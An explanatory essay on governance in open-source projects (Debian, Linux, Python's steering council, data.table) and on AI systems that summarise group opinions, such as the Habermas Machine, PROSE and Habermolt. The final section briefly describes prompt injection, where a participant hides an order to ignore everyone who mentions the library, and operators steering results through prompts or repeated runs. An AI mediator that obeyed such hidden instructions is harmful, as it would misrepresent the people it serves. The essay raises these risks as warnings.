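All members can also vote on the change itself, as they sometimes do in Debian, a Linux-based operating system with about 1,000 official developers. They rank the proposals along with a default option such as "further discussion". To pass, a proposal must beat the default, and with 1,000 developers, at least 48 must prefer it to the default. Among the proposals that pass, the one that beats every other head to head wins. If the majorities form a cycle, Debian disregards the narrowest defeats until one proposal is unbeaten.

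One of Debian's bitterest disputes was over systemd, a program that starts and supervises other software. Opponents thought it took on too many jobs and would drive out alternatives. In February 2014 Debian's technical committee split four to four, and its chair used his casting vote to make systemd the default. That autumn, Debian held a vote of all its developers on whether other software could depend on systemd. The winning option was that no resolution was required, which left the question to Debian's normal procedures. Several prominent developers gave up their roles around that time, and some dissenters started a fork called Devuan.

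The developers voted again in December 2019, this time on seven proposals. The winner was a compromise that gave systemd priority but supported work on alternatives. The ranked ballots produced a winner both times, but the dispute had lasted nearly six years.

### How far the freedom to fork limits leaders

Fogel argues that every benevolent dictator has limited power because contributors can copy the code and start their own version, called a fork. He compares such a leader to a king whose subjects could copy the kingdom and move to the copy. That king would have to govern more considerately than one whose subjects couldn't leave. If Fogel is right, the threat of a fork can restrain leaders even if forks rarely happen.

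Three recent forks test this argument, although the leaders in each case were companies. In January 2021 Elastic restricted the licence of its search software, Elasticsearch, to stop cloud providers from selling it as a service without an agreement. Amazon then forked the last open-source version as OpenSearch. In August 2023 HashiCorp similarly restricted the licence of Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers, and companies that relied on it started OpenTofu. In March 2024 the company Redis changed the licence of its fast database, also called Redis. Within days, former Redis contributors had launched Valkey with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle.

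The threat of a fork didn't stop Elastic, Redis or HashiCorp from dropping their open-source licences. Elastic added an open-source licence again in August 2024, and Redis did so in May 2025. HashiCorp had not restored Terraform's open-source licence by the time IBM bought the company in early 2025. Forks may have influenced Elastic and Redis, but we can't conclude that from their decisions alone.

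Redis had also moved to more shared leadership before the dispute. Its founder, Salvatore Sanfilippo, stepped down in 2020, and a core team of five, including developers from Amazon and Alibaba, took over. But the company owned the Redis name, and four years later it could still change the licence of future versions. So handing technical decisions to a group doesn't necessarily give that group control of the project.

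All three forks had backers that could pay full-time developers. A hobbyist who dislikes one decision has the same legal right to fork but would have to fix bugs, find users and keep up with security problems alone. Devuan has survived, but far more people use Debian. Well-known forks are also a poor sample, since people seldom hear about the ones that fail.

A fork can change how a project is run without replacing the project. In late 2014 contributors to Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, became frustrated with the company that controlled it and started a fork called io.js, run by a technical committee. The two projects merged in 2015 under a new foundation and kept the committee. Fogel's argument fits this case well because the people who left were doing much of the work. Leaders have less to fear from contributors who are few, divided or easy to replace.

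### Linux's filter and its plan for losing Torvalds

Linus Torvalds started the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in 1991 and still makes the final decision on changes to it. But other people have usually approved a change before it reaches him. A developer emails the change to a public mailing list and to the maintainer of the relevant part, such as networking or graphics. Reviewers comment, and the developer may have to send several revised versions. The maintainer adds an acceptable change to their own copy of the kernel, and sometimes passes it to a more senior maintainer before it goes to Torvalds. Developers combine these copies in a test version to find conflicts. Torvalds merges what the maintainers send him for two weeks in every nine or ten, and the remaining weeks are for fixing bugs.

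More than 100 maintainers work this way, each with their own repository. A typical release contains over 10,000 changes, or more than 150 a day, so Torvalds can't check them all and mostly has to decide whose judgement to trust.

This is a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, so a single maintainer can block a change, although Torvalds can overrule them. In early 2025 a maintainer refused to let developers add code in the programming language Rust that used his part of the kernel. Torvalds told him he didn't have to accept Rust in his own part, but couldn't stop developers from writing Rust code elsewhere that used it.

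Until recently the kernel had no written plan for replacing Torvalds. When he took a break in 2018, another senior developer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, temporarily took over and finished version 4.19. In January 2026 the project adopted a continuity document that applies if the people in charge of the main repository can't or won't continue. Within 72 hours, the organiser of the latest Maintainers Summit must open a discussion with that summit's invitees. The invitees then meet with the kernel's technical advisory board, and within two weeks they must tell other developers what will happen next.

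The document mainly specifies who calls the meeting and who attends, which Python's developers had to work out for themselves. It doesn't name a successor or set out how the group should choose one, but it allows for more than one replacement, so a committee could take over.

### How Python replaced its dictator

Guido van Rossum led the programming language Python for about 28 years, until he resigned in July 2018. Developers propose major changes to Python in documents called Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs), and he either decided on them himself or chose someone else to decide.

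PEP 572 proposed a way to store a value and use it within the same expression. *Python post-Guido*, by the journalist Edge (2018), describes enormous discussions on two mailing lists, where people kept repeating objections that the authors had already answered. Some hadn't read the proposal. Two polls came out against it, but van Rossum, who had become one of its authors, approved it. Soon afterwards he announced that he was leaving. *Transfer of power* (Coghlan, 2018) quotes his message, in which he said he never again wanted to fight so hard for a proposal and "find that so many people despise my decisions".

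Van Rossum didn't name a successor or say how the others should choose one. One developer suggested that the core developers, the trusted group who maintain Python, should vote on every new feature. Brett Cannon, another core developer, objected that changing majorities would damage the consistency that van Rossum's taste had given the language. Others wanted a group of three, but Łukasz Langa warned that a company could then control Python by employing two of its members.

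*PEP 8000* (Warsaw, 2018) summarises the seven proposals the developers eventually had to choose from. One kept a single leader and another had no leader or council. The rest used a group, but gave it different powers. An outside council, for instance, would only have checked whether future proposals were detailed enough and considered everyone they affected, while a council of elders would have judged whether enough of the community supported them.

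The organisers first planned to use instant runoff, which some developers had chosen at an in-person meeting. Nathaniel Smith objected to those developers imposing it on everyone else. *Python gets a new governance model* (Edge, 2018) reports that critics also pointed to the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. They said instant runoff hadn't reflected what voters wanted there, because a candidate who would have beaten each of the others head to head had lost.

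*Python Governance Electoral System* reports that support for a Condorcet vote reached 86 per cent at one point in a poll on the voting method. But only 25 of the 65 core developers on the forum took part, according to the discussion in *If you care about the voting method, please vote* (2018). One who didn't vote complained that he hadn't known the poll could change the rules. The organisers adopted the Condorcet method anyway and agreed to hold another vote if there was a tie or a cycle.

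In December, 62 of 96 eligible developers voted, by Cannon's count in snarky.ca's *An update on Python's governance* (2018). Some of the other 34 may have abstained because the voting instructions, published as a Python Enhancement Proposal, asked people not to vote if they had stopped contributing and planned to stay inactive.

A proposal for a five-person steering council won the vote on how to govern Python. It beat the leaderless model by 40 votes to 22 and the single-leader model by 44 to 15, according to *Python governance vote (December 2018)* (2018). The single-leader model came sixth out of seven, although the developers had worked under one leader for years. However, they were voting on an unnamed future leader, and many had wanted van Rossum to stay.

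Cannon guessed that the council won because most people had it as their second or third choice. The ballots partly support this. The council was the sole first choice on 18 ballots, more than any other proposal, and another 28 ranked it second or third. It would therefore have won on first choices alone. It would also have won under instant runoff, beating the leaderless model in the final round. The argument over voting methods didn't affect the result, but the developers couldn't have known that beforehand, and changing the method may have made the losers readier to accept the result.

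### What the council can do

Smith and Stufft (2018) based *PEP 8016*, the winning plan, on the rules of Django, a system for building websites, because they didn't want to experiment on Python. The council can accept or reject any proposal by a majority of the members who don't abstain. Members with a conflict of interest must abstain, so a member couldn't decide on their own proposal as van Rossum did with PEP 572. The council is supposed to seek agreement before voting and to delegate decisions where it can.

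The core developers limit the council's power by electing a new one after each major release and allowing no more than two members to work for the same employer. With a two-thirds majority of votes cast, they can also remove one member or the whole council, or change the rules. But the council can veto new core developers, and four of its five members can vote to expel an existing one.

Durbin (2019), in *2019 Steering Council Election Results*, reports that 69 of the 96 eligible developers voted in the first election, and they chose van Rossum as one of the five council members. The result came nearly seven months after he resigned. One developer had suggested postponing major language changes in the meantime.

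The rules have since changed, and voters now give each candidate up to five stars, according to Python Enhancement Proposals' *PEP 13* (2018). The two candidates with the most stars go to a run-off, and the one whom more voters scored higher wins the seat. The count repeats for each remaining seat, so a united majority could win them all. In the election for the 2026 council, 74 of 106 eligible developers voted, but Durbin (2025), in *PEP 8107*, lists only six candidates for the five seats, so the voters were in effect choosing one person to leave out.

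### Decisions under the steering council

*The Python Language Summit 2025* (Python Software Foundation, 2025) describes a discussion among Python's developers about the council's record. Eric Snow, a core developer, said that the language hadn't stagnated and that the council had handled sensitive matters well. But he called it a bottleneck, because its five volunteers need time to discuss everything and agree. Each new council has to catch up on unfinished proposals, even if most of its members stay the same. Several times, Snow had also thought a discussion was settled and was surprised when the council took a different view.

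The surprises come partly from how the council works. Its members often stay out of public discussions and announce a joint position later. Van Rossum could comment early as an ordinary developer, which gave people some idea of what he would accept. A council member who does the same may change their mind after talking to the other four. Barry Warsaw, a current member, thought the need to speak with one voice caused the most delay.

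The council has also found it hard to tell what the developers want. Thomas Wouters, by then a former member, recalled a discussion about adding a data compression method to Python. He thought opinion was going one way until a poll showed something very different. Warsaw replied that polls are useful but incomplete, because they leave out the millions of Python users who don't take part in the developers' forum and whom the council also has to represent.

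PEP 703, a large decision, was a plan to let Python programs run on several processor cores at once. It took about five months to go from submission to acceptance in 2023, according to a commenter on the council's later announcement about its JIT project. Edge (2026) reports that the steering council approved a council for packaging, the system for distributing Python software, in April 2026, more than a year after developers first proposed it. The new council will decide on most packaging proposals, as a similar group already does for Python's type system. This reduces the steering council's workload but adds another committee.

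In June 2026 the Python Steering Council stopped work on an experimental just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which is meant to speed up programs by translating parts of them into machine code as they run. *An announcement from the Steering Council regarding the JIT project* gave developers six months to get a formal proposal accepted. Otherwise, they would have to remove the JIT from the main code and continue it elsewhere. The experiment, which could previously continue unless someone stopped it, now needed a majority's approval to stay.

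In July, Ostrowski, Jin and Bucher (2026) drafted a proposal, *PEP 836*. Ostrowski was on the council, so the conflict-of-interest rule presumably barred her from voting on it. By early November they had withdrawn the proposal and Python was due to lose its JIT, according to PyCoder's Weekly, *Issue #759* (2026).

The council doesn't seem to have solved the problem that drove van Rossum out. At a meeting in March 2026, the Python Steering Council (2026) was still discussing complaints about repetitive arguments, uninformed comments and the time authors must spend on proposals. Five people now share the strain and can leave after a year, which may make it easier to bear.

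### What studies of handovers can show

*The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (2007), by Siobhán O'Mahony and Fabrizio Ferraro, follows Debian from its founding in 1993 to 2006, combining a history of the project's rules with a statistical analysis of who gained leadership positions. Debian's members created the formal post of project leader but limited its power. They elect a leader every year, whom they can overrule or remove, and they don't have to do any work the leader asks for. Members at first valued leaders' technical contributions and later gave more weight to their work building the organisation. The study can show how one community came to accept authority, but not that Debian survived because of its elections.

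Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, used software to compare the first and latest versions of governance files from 637 projects, although only 279 of the files had changed on different days. The average number of role types rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and the average number of action types covered by the rules rose from 3.86 to 4.46. More than half of each increase disappeared after they adjusted for the files' greater length. The share of rules about a project leader didn't change significantly, so the files provide no evidence that sharing power makes the leader's role disappear.

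Noori and colleagues measured what projects wrote, which may differ from what they did. They treated the absence of a file as rule by the founder, so they did not directly measure how power worked before a project had one. They cite earlier research which found that the most successful online game communities gave their administrators more power, which is a reason not to assume that sharing power always helps.

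In *Governance in Practice*, Oliveira and colleagues searched 8,000 popular projects and found usable files of this kind in only 54. The same title often came with different duties. A maintainer might only look after code in one project, but also manage releases, help newcomers and represent the project in another. Comparing projects with and without a "steering committee" could therefore group together very different arrangements. Oliveira and colleagues also found that the rules often concentrate technical and managerial duties in the maintainers. A founder might hand over to a group on paper while two or three people still do most of the work and make most of the decisions.

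### Did new rules rescue data.table?

The most detailed figures on a handover come from data.table, a popular package for handling large tables in the statistical language R. It depended on one main maintainer, and proposed changes were piling up. Contributors began discussing new rules in August 2023 and adopted them that December. The rules gave more people the rights to review and merge changes, explained how to earn those rights, and set out when to seek consensus and when to vote. *Governance Matters* (Oliveira, Amoakohene and colleagues, 2026) compared roughly a year before the reform with a year after it and tested whether the monthly trend in each measure had changed.

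| Measure | Before | After | Chance of so large a change in trend by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog of proposed changes | growing by 2.5 a month | shrinking by 1.0 a month | under 0.01% |
| People proposing changes each month | usually 3 or 4 | up to 14 | 7% |
| New contributors each month | about 1 | about 3 | 88% |
| Returning contributors each month | about a third as many as after | about 7 | 11% |

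The backlog provides the strongest evidence of improvement. The other tests are less informative than they seem because they measure whether growth sped up, not whether the numbers rose. If a project gains one new contributor a month before a reform and a steady three a month after it, the trend is flat in both periods, so these tests would not detect the increase.

The most striking result is that the average time to deal with a proposed change fell from more than 700 days to under a week, but this drop is probably exaggerated. The average covers only changes that maintainers had already accepted or rejected. A change proposed in early 2022 could have waited more than two years and still been counted, while one proposed in mid-2024 could have waited only months before the study ended. Slow cases from the second period would still have been open and so missing from the average. Even so, an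 average of a few days means that maintainers dealt with many new changes quickly.

Oliveira and colleagues also surveyed contributors and analysed 17 complete responses. Most were positive, but 70 per cent were neutral on whether decisions had become fairer. Eight of the 17 respondents had joined less than a year earlier, after the reform, so they couldn't compare it with what came before. The few negative answers about conflicts came from people with more than three years' experience. Two of the researchers belong to the data.table project.

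At about the time the rules changed, a grant from the US National Science Foundation paid for outreach, and the project also worked on translation and mentoring. Any of these could have brought in contributors. The new rules more plausibly explain the shrinking backlog, since they let more people review changes, but adding reviewers alone might have had the same effect.

Projects are most likely to reform when things are going badly, and some would have recovered anyway. Suppose 100 projects get into trouble, and 50 recover and 50 die regardless of what they do. Half of each group adopts new rules. A researcher who later looks for active projects with new rules will find 25, all of which improved after the reform, even though the reform had no effect. To avoid crediting the reform for these recoveries, researchers would have to start with projects in similar trouble, including those that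 later died, and compare the ones that reformed with the ones that didn't.

### Are the technical choices any better?

All these measures concern people, rules and workload, so they don't show whether a project chose the right features. A project can attract many contributors and accept too many of their ideas, or lose most of its contributors and still make excellent software. A large backlog might mean that the leader is overworked, or is right not to accept most of what people send.

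Technical choices are hard to judge even years later. The feature that van Rossum approved against the results of two polls has been in Python since 2019, but its staying there doesn't prove him right, because removing it would break programs that use it. Debian has kept systemd as its default, but most other large Linux distributions use it too, so Debian would have had trouble switching back even if it had chosen badly.

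Researchers could count how many accepted features a project later removes, but a council could do well on that measure by accepting almost nothing. Researchers would also need to know how good the rejected ideas were. They could check this for mutual funds, but an open-source project usually has no record of how well its rejected ideas would have worked, unless somebody develops them in a fork.

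Forks can also make mistaken rejections less harmful. Before submitting PEP 703, its author, Sam Gross, had built a separate version of Python that could run on several cores at once, so the council could judge working software instead of a prediction. The JIT's developers could also build a separate version outside the main code. If it makes Python much faster, the council will have evidence that it was too strict. But if nobody has the time or money to continue the work, the council may never find out.

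## Does AI distil a group's views into better choices?

Python's steering council has trouble finding out what the language's developers and users want. A language model can read thousands of comments in minutes and reduce them to one statement or a short list of options. Deputies and committee secretaries usually do this work.

An AI summary can please a group, represent its views, or lead it to a choice that turns out well, and success at one doesn't guarantee the others. In a town split between building a swimming pool and a library, everyone might happily endorse a statement that the town should invest in shared facilities, but that statement would represent the town badly because it hides the split. A list of the arguments on each side would represent the town better, but residents could still choose a building that nobody ends up using.

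### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. It looks for common ground among people who disagree, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works with a group of up to five people:

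1. Each member writes a short opinion and gives reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick which drafts the group will see. The rule is the Schulze method, a version of which Debian uses for its own votes.
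5. The members rank these statements themselves, which produces a winner.
6. Each member criticises the winner. The models use the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the members vote again.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the members never talk to one another. The predicted rankings in steps 3 and 4 amount to a simulated election. When the researchers tested the system with parts removed, this election had the largest effect on how strongly people endorsed the statements. The model predicting the rankings was small and dated, but it did better than a much larger general-purpose model because the researchers had trained it on participants' real rankings.

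Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 participants in the UK. Participants preferred its statements to those of people playing the role of mediator, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reports that more than 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements. That is a modest lead, since the share would be about 50 per cent if the two kinds of statement were equally good. But the AI wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

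Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler's team found no such change in groups whose members only shared their opinions, so the effect did not come simply from learning what others thought. Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, but the researchers got similar results with a demographically representative sample.

The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave minorities more than their share. Yet Sharoff (2026) points out in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that people's own opinions tended to move towards the majority's. The researchers found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and these shifts in opinion.

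These results are good evidence that people like the statements and reasonable evidence that the statements represent small groups. But no policy depended on the outcome, and Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would take part in good faith if one did.

### Consensus and deliberation

Tessler and colleagues see the Habermas Machine's statements as proposals that people can criticise, approve or reject, and don't want it to make binding decisions. They suggest using it in neighbourhood associations, school boards and universities, and more speculatively in negotiations over the wording of a law or treaty.

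They also hope it can ease a problem that the political scientist James Fishkin described. Ideally, everyone in a democracy would take part, count equally and think carefully about the issues, but a democracy usually has to give up one of these to get the other two. A national vote, for instance, includes everyone equally but involves little discussion. A mediator that can read any number of opinions might allow all three.

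One proposal for a town of 1,000 residents is to divide people into 100 virtual tables of ten. An AI system would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. People could check the statements at every level for views the model had made up, which would be easier than checking a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

Nesting groups like this can give a minority control. If every table, cluster and final round adopted the position of its majority, a position could win with the support of only six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000 residents. A mediator that looks for statements acceptable to everyone might avoid this, but the proposal is untested at that size. Tessler and colleagues also worry that statements for very large groups would be short and bland.

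A more basic objection is that seeking consensus isn't the same as deliberating. Zaghouani summarises an argument by the critic Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Habermas thought people need some consensus before they can have the right kind of discussion. A system that searches for the most widely acceptable wording may skip the stage where people challenge one another's reasons.

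This objection is strongest when one person knows a fact that the others don't, as in Stasser and Titus's experiments on choosing a student president. A mediator reads everyone's opinion, so it could show the group such a fact. But if it picks statements by how many people will endorse them, it is unlikely to include a fact that only one person believes. The Habermas Machine's designers deliberately left the quality of people's information out of the original system.

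The objection is weaker against a mediator that also reports disagreement. Tessler and colleagues note that common ground can take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", so people know what to argue about next. They also accept that people who never meet may write more frankly but may not build the trust they need to carry out a plan together.

Some people may not want to take part. Sharoff describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it. They judged the idea without seeing anything an AI mediator had written, so experience might change their minds.

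### Several statements instead of one

A group that is split in two can choose several statements instead of one vague one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for producing a slate, or short list, of statements that represent different parts of the group. The method uses a language model to predict how highly each person would rate any statement, and to write statements that a given set of people would rate highly.

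With n people and k statements, each statement represents about n/k people. The method guarantees some representation for every group of at least that size. If everyone in the group would give the same statement a certain rating or higher, even if nobody has written that statement yet, then at least one of them is assigned a statement on the slate that they give that rating or higher.

For example, suppose twelve people discuss how to spend the town's spare money, and the slate has room for three statements, so each statement represents four people. Eight people want the library and four want the pool. Everyone rates a statement for their own side at 6, one for the other side at 0, and a vague compromise at 3.

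The algorithm searches for the statement that best satisfies any group of four people, measured by the lowest rating among the four. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those four people aside and repeats the search among the rest. The final slate has two statements for the library and one for the pool. Three vague compromises would break the guarantee, because all four pool supporters would rate them 3 when they would rate another possible statement 6. Three library statements would also break it.

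If only three people wanted the pool, they would be too few for the guarantee to protect them. In this case the algorithm would still give them the compromise. After two library statements, one library supporter and three pool supporters would remain, and the compromise would be the best statement for all four.

Even for large groups, the guarantee is only that one member will have a good enough statement. It also assumes that a 5 from one person means the same as a 5 from another, a kind of comparison that Arrow rejected. And it holds only if the model's answers are perfect. In tests with GPT-4o, predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6, although the model put 87 per cent of pairs with different ratings in the right order.

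In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They surveyed 100 US residents and produced five statements, then asked another 100 people to rate them. They matched each statement to 20 of the raters to maximise the average rating. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

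This is strong evidence of representation, because the people who judged the statements hadn't supplied the opinions behind them. But the voting theory may have contributed little to the result. When Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked for five statements, 78 of the same 100 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings. A gap of six people could easily be different in another sample. The slate also leaves the conflict unresolved, so a legislature would still have to choose. Three statements supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one favoured legal abortion in cases of hardship along with other ways to make it rarer.

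A slate can also mislead by giving every view equal space. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, two statements of equal length make the group look evenly divided. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) addresses this with a system called PROSE. The user sets a total word count, and each view gets a share that matches its share of the group, so the nine people's view would get nine tenths of the words.

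Boehmer and colleagues also proved a version of the guarantee that allows for the model's mistakes. If the model's predictions can be off by one level and it makes no other errors, a large enough group may get statements up to two levels worse than the one it could have had.

They tested PROSE on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It scored between 3.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, higher than four simpler methods on every dataset, although two of its leads on reviews of an obesity drug could have been due to chance. However, GPT-4o assigned the scores, not the patients or residents. On the obesity drug, PROSE scored 3.39. A slate that GPT-4o produced by guessing patients' opinions without seeing any reviews scored 3.15, and one it produced after reading them scored 2.75. Because its slate scored higher without the reviews, the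 test may not measure representation very well.

### Polis and Habermolt

Participants in Polis, an online system, submit short statements and vote on one another's, so the system does not have to predict what they think. The software then groups people who vote alike and reports which statements capture each group's view. Taiwan and Australia have used it for national policy, according to Boehmer and colleagues.

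Polis produces a map of the disagreement instead of one agreed text. Participants write every statement and cast every vote, so a sceptic can check the results without trusting a language model. But a good compromise appears on the map only if someone submits it, and votes on short statements reveal little about people's reasons. A council can use the map to learn who disagrees about what, but it still has to make the decision.

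Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf (Low, Duys and colleagues, *HABERMOLT*, 2026). Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and can then join discussions on its own. In each discussion, it writes an opinion for the user, ranks the statements that agents have proposed and may add another. The website uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings and updates the winning statement whenever something changes. Users can correct their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time.

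When Low and colleagues studied the website, it had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, and the opinions were too alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, although nearly all the agents had substantial notes about their users. The average similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for those written after the agent interviewed its user about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is rough. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions.

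Low and colleagues suspect that the language models' own leanings were replacing the users' views. If so, adding agents does little to improve the result, because the agents' errors are correlated. Users did little to correct this, as only eight of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion and whose agents ran on the website ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked.

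Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a single statement from the same discussions. Statements that the agents' users would recognise as their own tended to be vague, and support tended to fall when statements were specific enough to act on. The website's method represented users best. A single request telling a language model to be specific produced the most practical statements.

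The two AI models judging this comparison sometimes disagreed sharply. One rated the specific statements as more representative of users than a plain summary 26 per cent of the time, and the other did so 87 per cent of the time. At least one of them must be a poor guide to what the users would think, and finding out which would require asking the users.

### When nobody names a rule

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what language models do when nobody gives them an aggregation rule. The models received two users' ratings of five options and had to recommend one option for both. In this example from the study, the ratings run from 0 to 10:

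| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total rating, but the first user would hate it. Option D leaves the less satisfied user better off than any other option would. When the users let the model decide how to combine their ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

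Du used 1,200 cases in which the option with the highest total rating differed from the one that was best for the less satisfied user. Half the cases used made-up ratings and half used real people's ratings of films. When the users didn't mention a rule for choosing, the models still recommended one option at least 93 per cent of the time. With the made-up ratings, GPT chose the option with the highest total in 96 per cent of its recommendations, Qwen in 59 per cent and Claude in 44 per cent. With the film ratings, GPT's share fell to 56 per cent and Claude's to 27 per cent, while Qwen's was 61 per cent. Nearly all the other recommendations were for the option that was best for the less satisfied user.

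When Du told the models which of the two rules to apply, they picked the right option in all 1,500 trials. When users said they wanted to decide how to trade off their preferences, the models almost always explained which option each approach would favour and asked which one to use. Only one of these 3,600 responses made a recommendation.

A group can therefore avoid most of the problem by choosing a rule before it asks for a result. Otherwise, chance or the choice of model may determine the recommendation. Repeating an identical request changed the recommendation in 8 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

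### When the opinions don't pick a winner

Sometimes the opinions are too close or too few to support a choice. In *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026) tested five models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. An organisation could use these without sending its members' comments to an outside company. The models labelled each of 474 reviews of four London restaurants ten times, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and the researchers averaged the results.

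The models' scores for the reviews matched the reviewers' own star ratings fairly well, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. Three of the five models did slightly better than GPT-5.2, a much larger model. Four of the five ranked the restaurant J. Sheekey first, and the other ranked The Ivy first.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues then tested how easily the winner could change. When they redrew each model's answers at random from the ten it had given, the same restaurant won at least 86 per cent of the time. When they redrew the reviewers instead, it won only 47 to 71 per cent of the time. The outcome depended much more on who had written reviews than on variation in the model's answers, so asking the model repeatedly would mostly give false reassurance.

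None of the models could show that one restaurant was best. On a scale from 0 to 4, their winners led by at most 0.08, and a convincing lead would have been at least 0.25. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of reviewers, confirming even the largest lead would take about ten times as many of them. The star ratings didn't identify a clear winner either. The result was the same for twelve restaurants in Madrid.

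Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues recommend reporting every option that could still be the best, along with the ranking. They also advise against rounding scores too early. All four London restaurants averaged "positive", so a summary with only that label would have shown a four-way tie, while naming only the winner would have hidden how close the others came. A leader shown several options that the group can't separate could reasonably choose among them on cost or her own judgement.

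### Unanimous AI's swarms

The company Unanimous AI uses live "swarms" instead of written opinions. Each person uses a graphical magnet to pull a shared on-screen puck towards an answer, and pulls harder by keeping the magnet close to the puck as it moves. Algorithms use people's behaviour to estimate how strongly they feel, and weight their pulls accordingly. A decision usually takes 10 to 60 seconds.

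Rosenberg and Willcox, who both work for the company, compared swarms with three voting methods in *Artificial Swarms find Social Optima*. They divided 170 people into seven groups and gave them 100 questions, each with a choice of three fruits. Within each group, every member had one of two conflicting tables showing what each fruit would pay them, from nothing to 25 cents, and knew only their own payments. The best answer was the fruit that earned the whole group the most.

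The swarms found the best answer 82 per cent of the time. Nobody voted in the experiment, but Rosenberg and Willcox calculated that plurality voting would have scored 63 per cent, pairwise majority 60 per cent and the Borda count 58 per cent. They assumed that people would vote for whatever paid them most, and counted a tie that included the best answer as half a success.

The comparison also favours the swarms because a ranking doesn't show how much people care. In the paper's example, one part of the group earns 20 cents for apple, 5 for orange and nothing for grape. The other earns 5 cents for apple, 15 for orange and 10 for grape. If the two parts are equal, apple earns the most, an average of 12.5 cents per person. Plurality voting produces a tie between apple and orange, while the Borda count and pairwise majority both choose orange, which averages 10 cents.

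A fairer comparison would let people rate each fruit. If everyone gave their true payments as ratings, adding them up would identify the best answer every time. Some people would probably exaggerate, and swarms may be better at limiting this, but the study didn't test whether they are. Swarm members also had an incentive to compromise that was absent from the calculated votes, because a group that twice failed to agree within 60 seconds earned nothing.

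### Do the choices turn out well?

The swarm experiment at least measured what people gained from their choices, even if the gain was only a few cents. Rosenberg and Willcox also cite an earlier study by the company and Oxford University, in which groups of financial traders predicted four market prices each week for three months. They report that forecasts were 26 per cent more accurate when the traders worked as a swarm. Better forecasts can improve decisions, but the study didn't compare the swarm with a leader who had the final say.

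The other studies measured whether people liked a statement, whether it represented them, or how stable a ranking was. None compared the real results of a choice that AI distilled from a group with those of a leader's own choice, so they give no direct evidence that AI mediation leads to better choices than a good leader would make.

A company could test this on decisions it makes often and can score, such as which products to stock. A manager would first write down her choice. The AI would then summarise her staff's views and draw up a shortlist, from which the staff would choose. Whenever the two choices differed, a coin toss would decide which one the company carried out. Some of the staff's choices should come from a plain vote without AI, because any improvement might otherwise come from asking the staff rather than from the AI.

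### Manipulation and control of the prompt

The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they really think. Its voting rule uses only rankings, so nobody can gain by giving an option an extreme score. But the system predicts those rankings from written opinions, so someone could exaggerate their opinion to pull the statement towards their side. Tessler and colleagues say the effects of such exaggeration are hard to predict, and that repeat users may learn to exploit the system.

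A participant could also hide instructions to the model in an opinion, such as an order to ignore everyone who mentions the library. Fish et al. and Boehmer et al. both warn about this kind of attack, and neither group considers its system ready for important political decisions.

Whoever runs the system has more influence than any participant. They choose the question, the model, the instructions and the voting rule, which gives them the same kind of power as a chair who sets the order of votes. The Habermolt tests used two different prompts with the same model and the same opinions. An AI judge then scored how easily someone could act on the resulting statements. The average was 1.8 out of 5 with a prompt for the position that most people would endorse, and 3.9 with a prompt to be specific. Participants who saw only the final statement could not tell which prompt had produced it.

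A leader who controls the system can also keep asking until she likes the answer. In Du's study, an identical request to Claude Sonnet 5 produced a different recommendation in a fifth of the repeated cases. The leader could then present the answer she likes as the group's view, which would be harder to argue with than her own opinion. To prevent this, a group could agree beforehand on the prompt, the rule and the number of runs, and publish every result.

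Participants can also check the output themselves. Fish and colleagues suggest letting them vote on one another's statements as well as the AI's, and rejecting the AI's slate if the votes reveal a large group that it failed to represent. Zaghouani proposes linking each clause of a statement to the opinions behind it. The system would rewrite the statement without one of those opinions to see whether the clause disappeared, and people could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. Such checks would slow the system, and evidence from Habermolt suggests that few people would use them unprompted.

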